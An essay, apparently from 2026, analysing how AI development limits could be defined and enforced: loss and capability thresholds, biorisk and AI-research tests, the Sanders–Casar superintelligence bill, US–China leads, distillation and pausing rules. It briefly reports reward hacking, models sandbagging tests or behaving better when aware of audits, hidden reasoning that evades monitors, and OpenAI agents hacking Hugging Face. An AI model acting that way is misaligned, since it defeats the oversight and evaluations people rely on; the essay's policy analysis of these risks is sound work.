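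Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison is possible. According to thezvi, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data with OpenAI's permission, divided the text the same way OpenAI does, and got 0.819. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called this access a special case and suggested measuring loss per byte in future. OpenAI can't easily share the test data with every competitor and regulator because the data are its internal code.

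### What a loss limit would miss

Pachocki also concedes that loss doesn't measure gains made after pretraining. Kaplan considers this a serious flaw in a limit, and uses OpenAI's models to show why. The index in this table is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the figures are from 机器之心.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
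| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through the more capable o3. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Kaplan concludes that a model with a low loss has at least a certain level of capability, but one with a high loss isn't necessarily weak.

thezvi notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so a loss limit would not have captured most of the progress from reasoning models. According to 机器之心, METR found that since early 2026 OpenAI's loss has been falling roughly 4 to 10 times as fast as before, but scores on the capability index have not sped up nearly as much. Some of the sudden fall in loss may not be real. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement,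 though thezvi doubts it.

Kaplan also objects that a company could easily make its loss look worse. Developers usually shrink the adjustments to a model's weights near the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A company could change how it does this, or train partly towards another objective, and end up with a higher loss but an equally good model after reinforcement learning. It would give up almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low loss. It wouldn't have to cheat deliberately, since a limit would discourage companies from fixing problems that raise the loss in this way.

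Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a flaw in how one of them rewards a model can teach it to chase scores by any means. As evidence, he compares four Claude models that entered post-training at the same time. In an automated audit of misbehaviour, the smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67 (lower is better). The scores of the two in between also improved with size.

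Kaplan admits that four models from one company are not much evidence. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better because it recognised the audit. Stronger pretraining carries a risk too, because it lets models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Kaplan accepts this but expects better pretraining to produce better monitors as well.

The two companies disagree less than they seem to. Pachocki asks for limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and Kaplan wants to keep loss as an early warning. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan would base the limit itself on a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working within the companies would check the numbers. Keeping loss as an early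 warning alongside these measures seems the better plan, because loss, unlike them, is available before reinforcement learning starts, when the company can still change course.

### A combined index

An index such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* includes gains from every stage of training, because the benchmarks test the finished model. Kaplan argues that it is also harder to manipulate than loss. To get a lower score, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and auditors have a good chance of catching a lie.

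A limit at 180 on Anthropic's version of the index would have separated released models from unreleased ones in late 2026. Anthropic's best public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. Two of Anthropic's internal models scored above 180, with 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. Both models already existed when they were scored, however, so a limit like this can restrict what a company does with a model but can't stop the company from training it.

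Such a limit would also need to be more precise than the index. Epoch AI scores Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, with a range of 159.3 to 165.8, and GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7, with almost the same range. A limit at 162 would restrict Claude Fable 5 and permit GPT-5.5 Pro because of a difference that may be noise.

The version of the index matters even more. Anthropic's version gives Fable 5 a score of 169.9, over seven points higher than Epoch AI's, a difference about as large as the gap between Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's November model. Settings matter too. Kaplan's comparison isn't quite fair to OpenAI, since Anthropic tested Claude with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with public ones. A rule would have to name the version, the benchmarks and the settings, and someone would have to update them as models become too capable for the tests.

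A single number can also rise for reasons unrelated to danger. A model that gets much better at law and French may pass the limit, while one that gets slightly better at running AI experiments stays below it.

### Tests for a named capability

Testing directly for the dangerous capability avoids this problem. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, describes a test in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to the model and some without. The evaluator measures how much access to the model raises the success rate.

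Tests that compare people working with and without the model come closest to measuring what a limit is meant to control, but their results can be hard to interpret. Suppose 50 novices work without the model and 5 succeed, while another 50 work with it and 10 succeed. The model seems to raise the success rate by 10 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 24. To measure the effect to within 5 points either way, the evaluator would need about 380 people in each group.

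So the wording has to settle whether a model can go ahead when its test result is unclear. The model can go ahead if a regulator must show that it helps attackers before restricting it, but has to wait if the developer must first show that it doesn't. Two rules with the same test and threshold can thus have opposite results, and companies and regulators will probably fight harder over the burden of proof than over the threshold.

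For a while, companies could avoid the question because their models clearly failed the tests. Researchers kept building harder tests so that a low score could still rule out a dangerous capability, but by early 2026 models were starting to max out even METR's set of long software tasks (*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, 2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR found that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

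Once a model gets the top score on a test, a regulator can't tell from the result whether the model is slightly over a limit or far over it. The result could still trigger a restriction, but only if the rule counts a top score as a reason to wait. The other weakness is that evaluators can test only for capabilities someone has thought of. Pachocki expects there to be powerful capabilities that nobody is testing for, which is the best reason to keep a general measure alongside the specific ones.

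### Compute combined with purpose

Forethought would restrict a training run only if it exceeds a compute threshold and aims at a capability on Forethought's list, such as meaningfully automating AI research. This would not restrict a large model for cancer research, which has a different purpose, or a student's small experiment in automating research, which uses too little compute.

There are two ways to apply this. One is to require companies to get permission for every run above the threshold, and to grant it if they are trusted, accept oversight and agree not to improve the automation of AI research. The other is to have no permits and legally forbid anyone to make a system above the threshold that meaningfully improves that automation. Forethought considers permits more restrictive and the prohibition riskier.

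The two versions also differ because a company asking for a permit makes a promise about what it will try to do, while the prohibition applies to what it has made. A company could sincerely set out to build a better coding assistant and end up with a model that is excellent at AI research. It would have kept its promise but broken the prohibition. This is likely to happen often because general training produces many abilities together, so purpose alone is a poor basis for a limit.

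Purpose is still useful as evidence. A company that wants to automate research will usually write plans for it, collect records of experiments, and build practice tasks in which the model trains other models. Because so few companies could afford the training runs, Forethought expects that inspectors could audit capabilities during training or work inside the companies. Violators would risk severe penalties, including prison or a ban on further training.

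A reader of Forethought's proposal objected that it would be hard to draw a bright line around AI that can do AI research. Forethought answers this kind of objection by pointing out that fraud is illegal even though no law lists every way to commit it. That is a fair point about rules in general, but courts have worked out what fraud is over centuries of cases, and prosecutors usually have to prove that someone meant to deceive. Courts have no such history to help them interpret "meaningfully automate". A regulator could partly make up for this by publishing worked examples, as tax authorities do.

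Requiring both conditions also means that a compute threshold set too high can exempt a project that meets the other condition. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would exempt project C, even though the company openly plans to use it for AI research. A threshold of 10²⁵ would cover C. Project B also exceeds 10²⁵, but its stated purpose is vaccines, so its coverage depends on whether the rule goes by the company's aims or by what the model can do.

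### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026 tries to define the dangerous systems in words. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

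*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also includes systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

Other descriptions of the bill set a higher bar. A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office refers to systems that surpass human intelligence. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports a definition based on exceeding human ability, and ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes systems superior to humans in most domains.

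With "match" instead of "exceed", the ban covers human-level general AI, which most people wouldn't call superintelligence. It might even cover models already on sale if the comparison is with an average adult, because a frontier model in 2026 writes, translates, programs and does mathematics better than most people. The same model may fall well short if the comparison is with the best expert in every field.

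Critics could object that the bill, read this way, bans far more than its title suggests. Supporters could reply that the low bar is deliberate. A system that matches people at AI research might help to build one that greatly exceeds them, so a ban that starts only at superhuman ability could come too late. That is a reasonable argument for a safety margin, but it would be more honest to label it as one than to define human-level AI as superintelligence. S. 2938 has a narrower definition, which combines superhuman performance across domains with long-term autonomy and the potential to modify itself to get round human control.

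Sanders and Casar's summary mentions no exemption for narrow AI. Project A hardly needs one, because a program that only reads mammograms doesn't perform a broad range of tasks. Project B is less clear. It works in only one domain, but the definition refers to "domains or tasks", and B might predict mutations, design enzymes and classify genes better than any human can. A lawyer could argue that these are a broad range of tasks. Replacing "or" with "and" would probably exclude B.

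The part about modification deals with a real problem, since a customer can add tools or autonomy to a model that lacked them. But "easily" needs a limit on the resources a modification takes. The definition could count as easy any modification that takes less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, which would cover most of the fine-tuning that Davidson and colleagues surveyed.

The clause about disempowering humanity is the hardest to apply. Nobody can directly test whether a system could do this, so evaluators would have to infer it from separate tests of hacking, persuasion and planning. The clause works better as a statement of the law's purpose than as a limit a company could check before a training run.

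Vague wording does more harm in this bill than in a permit system. A company can ask whether it needs a permit, but an engineer who could face 20 years in prison needs to know beforehand what the crime is. American courts can also strike down criminal laws that are too vague. The bill has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times, so its wording may matter most as a model for later bills.

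### Wording for projects B and C

A workable limit for these projects could use compute to decide which models to examine and a specific test to decide what to do about them. Suppose developers had to report any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, counting pretraining and everything after it. B and C would have to report, and A would not. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, this threshold would still cover models as capable as C for a little over two years, so a yearly review should be frequent enough.

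For C, the rule could then read:

*Before using a new model for research meant to improve later models, the developer must have an independent evaluator test it on a fixed set of AI research tasks. If it completes at least 10 per cent more of them than the comparison model, the developer must wait 90 days.*

Each new model should be compared with the last model that went through a wait. If it were compared with the previous model instead, a company could release eight models in a row that each did 9 per cent better, and roughly double the score without a wait. The tasks also have to be hard enough that the comparison model fails a good share of them, or the new one has no room to improve.

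B needs a different test, because its score on AI research tasks would be zero. The rule could read:

*If experts using the model do better at a harmless stand-in for pathogen design than experts using published tools, the developer may give access only to vetted laboratories.*

The stand-in might be a virus that infects only bacteria. The test measures marginal risk because it compares B with published tools, so the restriction would lapse if equally good tools became freely available.

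Both tests will sometimes give unclear results. By the earlier estimates, limiting B to vetted laboratories would keep about 95 per cent of its benefits, and selling C but withholding it from AI researchers would keep about 90 per cent. An unnecessary restriction would therefore lose fairly little in either project, so an unclear result should count against the developer. An unnecessary ban on a model would lose much more, so it would be fairer to ask the regulator for stronger evidence before imposing one.

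## Whether a limit holds when rivals keep building

A 90-day wait for project C restrains only the companies that observe it. A competitor or another country may continue the same work. Someone may fine-tune a permitted model until it can do what the limit was meant to prevent, or publish weights that give everyone that ability. A company subject to the wait may also continue the restricted work under another name.

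### How large the leads are

How long a company can wait alone without falling behind depends on how far ahead it is. The leading American companies are close together. GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year from March 2023, but the longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. A 90-day wait could use up nearly all of such a lead.

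Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the public figures, because American companies often keep their best models internal for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

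Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV. By November the gap seemed to be widening again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives an estimate of up to nine months, after the US tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American developers made their models harder to copy.

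These estimates differ partly because a gap is hard to define, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Suppose the best American model scores 150 in January, a new American model scores 160 in June, and a Chinese model scores 155 in October. The gap is nine months if measured from the January model, which the Chinese model has beaten, or four months if measured from the June model, which it hasn't.

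The gap also varies by capability. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 practically matched Anthropic's most advanced model at a fraction of the cost, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). But British and American government testers found it well below the frontier at hacking (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In ChinaTalk's view, the gap is smallest in agentic coding. That makes a limit on automated AI research less likely to hold, because such research is mostly software work.

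### When stopping alone buys time

Suppose two developers, North and South, are working toward a dangerous capability. North is three months of work away from it and seven months ahead of South. If nobody stops, North reaches it in month 3. If North stops for six months, it gets there in month 9. South needs ten months, seven to reach North's current position and three more after that, so North still gets there first.

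If North stops for a year, South gets there first, in month 10. The world has gained seven months, and South has the lead.

| North's lead | South's speed while North is stopped | North stops for | Delay gained | Who gets there first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Full | 6 months | 2 months | South, by 4 months |
| 7 months | Full | 6 months | 6 months | North, by 1 month |
| 7 months | Full | 12 months | 7 months | South, by 5 months |
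| 7 months | Half | 12 months | 12 months | North, by 1 month |

If South keeps its full speed, stopping alone can't gain more time than North's lead. The last row gains more because South depends on North for part of its progress. (It assumes that South returns to full speed when North restarts.)

The two-month lead is typical among American competitors. An American company loses little by waiting 14 days alone, but it has good reason to want its competitors to accept the same rule before it waits six months. The harm from losing the lead depends on who gains it. If South is as careful as North, the world still gets two extra months and loses little.

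In the example, this kind of failure would appear as a shrinking gap between North and South. Outsiders might be late to notice, since benchmarks mostly cover released models.

### How much China relies on American models

Chinese developers learn partly by distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs. In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

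The think tank IFP (the Institute for Progress) has estimated how much distillation helps Chinese AI companies. As ChinaTalk explains, the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP thinks distillation cuts that lead in half.

Sixteen times the computing power is four doublings. If each doubling adds equally to that lead, each is worth a little over three months, so an American company that gave up half its computing power would lose about three months of its lead.

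The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and favours slowing it, estimates in *How to pace the US frontier* that China would take about a year to catch up if the US halted. It puts the present US lead at four to eight months. These figures imply that China would cover the gap at between a third and two thirds of the speed the US did. The US could therefore slow down for some months without falling behind, and speed up again if China was about to overtake it.

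The estimate may be too optimistic if the best American models are already on sale, because Chinese companies could learn from them until they caught up. Holding back new models would help. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies delayed release by six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new material to learn from, so the real gap might hardly change.

Nobody has measured this dependence well. mtslive, in *America First*, makes a similar case for slowing down unilaterally but calls it speculation. Rivals can also follow a leader without copying its outputs. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein model, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

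Chinese companies could also come to depend less on copying. ByteDance's founder has banned his AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* says he did so partly because he thinks copying can close a gap with the leader but makes it hard to overtake them. An American slowdown might persuade other Chinese companies to do more research of their own.

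American developers now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect mass copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, at a possible cost of 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. It doesn't expect this to last. Customers can still see the actions a coding agent takes, which are useful training data in themselves. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, adds that once one Chinese developer has distilled an ability, others can freely distil it from that developer's model. Toner (2026) told the Senate that the three leading American companies treat distillation by competitors as a breach of their terms of service, but contract terms are a weak deterrent for a company in another country.

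### Fine-tuned models and open weights

It may be hard to notice when someone has fine-tuned a permitted model into a prohibited one. The developer can inspect the training data and test the result if the customer uses its fine-tuning service, but if the customer has the weights, there may be no sign until someone publishes the new model or uses it to do harm.

The most useful precaution is to try the modification before outsiders do. AI Futures Project suggests fine-tuning models on AI research tasks to catch any that deliberately underperform in tests. The same exercise would show how much capability an outsider could add to a permitted model. Forethought accepts that preventing such modifications might be too difficult, which would undermine its whole proposal.

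The spread of an ability through open weights is easy to see, because anyone can count the downloads, but nobody can reverse it.

A government can restrict published models inside its own borders. The Trump administration might ban Chinese models, El Financiero reports, but American businesses that rely on them would probably object. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model. A ban would hurt companies like Polsia far more than it would hurt an attacker, who could download the model anyway. Anthropic wants a crackdown on large-scale distillation but says it has never advocated a ban on open weights, according to Willison.

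A limit on closed models can keep an ability from spreading widely, but perhaps only for the four to nine months that open models take to catch up. That delay would help more against hacking than against pathogens.

### Relabelled work

A developer could also continue restricted research and call it safety work. Amodei's waiting period has the same weakness. One warning sign would be a capability score that rises faster than the permitted work can explain.

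AI Futures Project proposes that the government require each company to spend a minimum share of its computing power on safety research and to publish the code and results, with a few exceptions. A company that used this share to improve its models instead would be paying for research that its competitors could also use. Auditors would only have to check that the company had published the work, not decide whether it counted as safety research.

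A company won't run experiments on its best models if it has to publish the methods behind them, so the safety research may become less relevant. AI Futures Project would start with 5 per cent of computing power and raise the share to perhaps 25 per cent. The initial share is small enough that little would be lost if companies misused all of it.

Auditors need to work inside a company to check whether it follows such rules. METR has had this kind of access at Anthropic, but a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project post points out that the access is voluntary and a company can withdraw it. Another reader compares it with banking, where examiners have a legal right to enter. Without that right, a company could stop cooperating when the findings became inconvenient.

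Auditors also need the power to act on what they find. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework in which the government must test a model before release but can't block it. If the testers miss their deadline, the developer can release the model anyway.

### Narrow and broad limits

Broad limits are easier to enforce than narrow ones. Inspectors can check for large computing projects by looking at chips, electricity and running time, but a cap on such projects would stop project B as well as project C. A limit on what models learn would spare B, but as the AI researcher Beren notes, inspectors would have to continuously monitor the data and practice tasks used in every big training run. Companies could justify training on machine-learning tasks by arguing that they also improve a model's biology skills, and end up with a model that can do AI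 research.

Other proposals fall between these extremes:

| Limit | What inspectors check | Useful work it stops | Likely way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on large training runs | Chips, electricity and running time | Large models for any purpose | More efficient training |
| At least 70% of computing power serves customers | How the company uses its chips | Much of the company's own research | Paying a customer to generate training data |
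| AI research may use only models at least nine months old | Which tasks each model works on | Little outside AI research | Calling the task something else |
| No training on AI research tasks | Data and tasks in every large run | Some programming and mathematics | Claiming the tasks are for biology |
| Maximum risk per month | The company's whole operation | Only work that assessors find too risky | Pressure on the assessors |

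The 70 per cent, nine-month and monthly-risk rules come from AI Futures Project. The nine-month rule is a much longer version of Amodei's waiting period. Both should be easier to accept for people who doubt that AI progress will accelerate out of control. One reader objects that it would be hard to determine when a model's training has ended.

AI Futures Project thinks a ceiling on risk would be the best rule if assessors could apply it well, because it slows a company only when slowing makes the world safer. Its example is 1 per cent existential risk per company per month, or about 11 per cent over a year. That is very high for a legal limit, and assessors could not reliably tell 1 per cent from 3. A government could also use risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a rule about chips.

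Supporters of narrow limits reply that companies would have less reason to cheat, because they could still make large profits from everything else. Suppose a company earns $50 billion a year from permitted products and could add $20 billion through secret restricted work. If caught, it would lose both the $20 billion and a year's permitted earnings. On average, cheating pays if the chance of discovery is below 29 per cent. If a broader limit left the company only $5 billion in permitted earnings, cheating would pay at any chance below 80 per cent. A narrow limit can therefore work with less reliable inspection, which partly makes up for its being harder to inspect.

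But a broad limit needn't destroy the business. Under the simplest pause that AI Futures Project describes, companies would use all their computing power to serve customers with existing models, which could be very profitable for a while. And the reply is weakest for automated AI research. If the company in the example expected a runaway lead worth $500 billion, cheating would pay unless the chance of discovery was above 91 per cent. Prison sentences for executives might deter cheating better than lost profits.

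### Who wants to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Its more than 1,300 eventual signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026). They argued that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone.

The open letter reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. It doesn't call for a slowdown, though people often describe it that way, so someone who opposes slowing down now could consistently sign it.

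After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). According to the blogger Alberto, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development in September, and Altman also agreed to admit independent evaluators.

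Amodei's plan has three steps. Evaluators would first work inside each company, then companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and finally governments would seek agreement with China. The Indian Express reports that he says some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support. Competition law is an obvious obstacle, because competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel.

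Amodei doesn't want American companies to slow down by more than their lead over China. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. If they can't name a number, they can object that the lead is too small however large it becomes.

### Governments' reactions

President Trump rejected the September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026) reports that he told foreign leaders in November that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that his government opposes any form of robust regulation. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, says the US is only six to nine months ahead of China and "every month counts". The fear of losing that lead is reasonable if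 China would keep going at full speed, as in the first three rows of the North and South table, but much less convincing if China depends heavily on American models.

The administration prefers voluntary commitments. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for all AI), which companies signed with Trump on 29 September. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. These steps don't slow anyone down, but the auditors could later help to enforce a limit.

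Chinese reactions have been hostile. The state-run *Global Times*, quoted by Alberto, accused Amodei of trying to preserve America's "monopolistic hegemony". The suspicion is understandable, because Amodei also wants tighter controls on chips for China and thinks a wider American lead would make later negotiations easier. China has also rejected the distillation claims and threatened countermeasures if the US uses them to hold back China's AI industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). IFP recommends using the two governments' existing dialogue on AI to prepare ways of verifying an agreement, which would be useful even if neither side wants a limit yet.

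According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), Sacks has called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The charge deserves to be taken seriously because Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field, and a rule that held every company at its current level would protect that position. Rich companies can also afford costly audits more easily.

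Whether the charge is fair depends on the rule. Making companies wait before they use a new frontier model for AI research mainly burdens the leaders, since smaller companies have no such model. A permit that only established companies could realistically get would help those companies. A crackdown on distillation would also help them, whatever its merits for safety. OpenAI itself says that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI, not any single company or interest group.

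### What the US government can require now

Congress hasn't passed a law that expressly lets the federal government cap training runs or make a company wait. The government's clearest power is over exports. It can slow China by restricting the chips that reach it, but this doesn't slow American companies.

AI Futures Project believes the government could already make American companies slow down with little preparation. Readers of its post disagree about the legal basis, and none of them is a legal authority. They discuss two statutes:

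- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives the president powers over foreign economic dealings in an emergency. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that it doesn't authorise tariffs. One reader expects judges to be just as sceptical of using it to limit AI.
- The Defense Production Act lets the president direct materials and facilities towards national defence. Governments have used it to make factories produce more. Using it to make data centres do less would be new, and a company would probably sue.

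It seems safest to treat both powers as untested. The same reader thinks a new law and the rules under it would take four to six years. Another reader replies that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Both could be right, so there is good reason to draft a bill before an emergency.

Two existing rules would at least help reveal a problem, though neither lets the federal government stop a training run. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Listed companies must report a cyber incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material.

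### Resilience instead of restraint

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should mostly give up trying to stop the spread of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that the cost keeps falling. They say a limit that held would require drastic surveillance and unprecedented international cooperation, and would leave a few companies in control, so that one failure could affect everyone.

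"AI as Normal Technology" favours resilience, which means making society better able to withstand misuse and accidents. A model that writes a persuasive e-mail has no way to distinguish marketing from fraud, but a mail filter or a bank may be able to catch the fraud. These defences work whichever model the criminal used, and they still work after someone publishes a model's weights.

The short leads support their view. A government that relies on a limit alone may have only a few months before the same ability is available elsewhere. For project B, the government should also make sure that DNA synthesis companies screen orders, because an attacker with someone else's biology model would still need the DNA.

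Resilience is less convincing as an answer to project C. Automated AI research could speed up inside one company without spreading, and defences against misuse wouldn't slow it down. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that progress will be gradual, because people and institutions take decades to adopt a new technology. That is a good argument about how fast AI will change the economy, but it is weaker for research inside an AI company, where developers can use a new model as soon as they have trained it.

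## When to resume or release

If companies do observe a training pause or a 90-day wait, someone has to decide when it ends.

### Delays that lapse and delays that never end

A company that has stopped a training run pays for idle chips every day while its rivals catch up, and nobody can see the harm it may have prevented. If the company never said what result would justify resuming, managers who want to resume don't have to produce one, and the delay tends to lapse. Governments face the opposite pressure. An official who lifts a ban gets the blame if something goes wrong and little credit if all goes well, so a ban can stay in place after the reason for it is gone.

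The moratorium on nuclear testing is an example of a pause that lapsed. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a treaty, but they did not agree on what would end the moratorium if the talks went on for a long time. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks.

Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* summarises a 2023 debate about pausing AI, in which Matthew Barnett gave three examples of permanent delays: bans on genetic engineering, regulation so strict that American companies almost stopped building nuclear plants, and the ban on above-ground nuclear tests. The test ban is a poor example because the 1963 treaty never had an end date. The nuclear plants are a better one because nobody had set out to stop building them.

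A long delay can also make resuming more dangerous if it leads to the abrupt jump in ability that Bostrom warned about. Astral Codex Ten argues that gradual progress is safer because it leaves time to find faults in weaker systems.

### What can end a delay

A date is the easiest condition to check, but it doesn't account for what people learn in the meantime. The organiser of the 2023 debate couldn't find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause, partly because developers would probably need that long to prepare their next big training run anyway. A better date would depend on the lead over rivals. If the West were about to build dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the West could wait just under two years. But nobody knows exactly how near the danger is, and recent estimates of the American lead range from about four to nine months.

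Ending a delay only when a safety result is achieved ties the delay to its purpose. In August 2026 OpenAI told staff that they couldn't continue certain training runs until the runs met new security requirements. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said the pause would last "as long as it takes to get there", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

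Delaying a capability until a required result is achieved works only if people can tell when that has happened. Expansión's *Queremos asegurarnos de que sea seguro* (2026) reports that when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, it explained that a model should stay within its task without becoming negligent when it meets an obstacle. That is a sensible aim, but no outsider could tell when the company had found the right balance. A delay also amounts to a ban if nobody knows how to achieve the required result.

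Anthropic combined the two kinds of condition when it moved its next training run to January. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* quotes Amodei promising to extend the delay if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by then. *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic alone decides what "satisfied" means.

A delay can also last until people outside the company are ready for the capability. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes measures that make a harmful use harder to attempt, measures that stop the attempt from succeeding, and measures that limit the damage if it succeeds. Against attacks on a power grid, these could be better intruder detection, stronger cyber defence, and spare equipment with a plan for fast repairs.

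This condition suits hacking, since defenders can count how many flaws they have fixed. Anthropic followed similar reasoning when it gave defenders a head start with Mythos Preview. The condition's weakness is that the developer doesn't control the defences, and there may be nobody responsible for finishing them. A delay at the frontier also gives defenders only a limited time, because falling costs let many more developers build the same thing. Bernardi and colleagues note that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later another company claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

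Public consent is the most demanding condition. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, requires strong public support and broad scientific consensus on safety before its proposed prohibition on developing superintelligence is lifted, but sets no numbers. If "broad consensus" means nine in ten AI researchers, a small minority could keep the prohibition in place for decades, whereas a threshold of six in ten could end it while a large minority of experts still expected disaster.

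Consensus may be easier to reach than it looks, because evidence can settle disagreements about predictions. David Manheim, who took part in the 2023 debate, became convinced that the two sides differed mostly in their predictions and much less in their values. Nora Belrose, on the other side, expected that the decision to lift a pause would become a political fight with little connection to the state of safety research.

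OpenAI accepts a version of the consent condition for rapid recursive self-improvement. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) states that whether and how to proceed must depend on keeping human control and on "informed democratic choices", but doesn't name a vote or an institution that would make the choice. The Sanders and Casar bill does name an institution. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes a pause that ends when a new cabinet-level agency is running and has set rules and a process for reviewing models. This condition is easy to verify, but anyone who wanted the pause to be permanent could block the agency's budget or appointments.

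Consent seems best suited to decisions that nobody can reverse. It would be excessive for a single product like project B.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Several companies have published rules for when they would stop, and Anthropic's were the clearest. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each needed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

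Anthropic began to loosen the policy well before it dropped this commitment. It had promised to define safety level 4, including tests that would warn when a model was approaching it, by the time it reached level 3. When Claude Opus 4 triggered level 3 in May 2025, Obsolete found that the policy had capability thresholds for level 4 but not the detailed warning tests. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 version of the policy outdated. Eight days before the release, Anthropic also stopped requiring level 3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders, saying the threats at that level didn't call for it.

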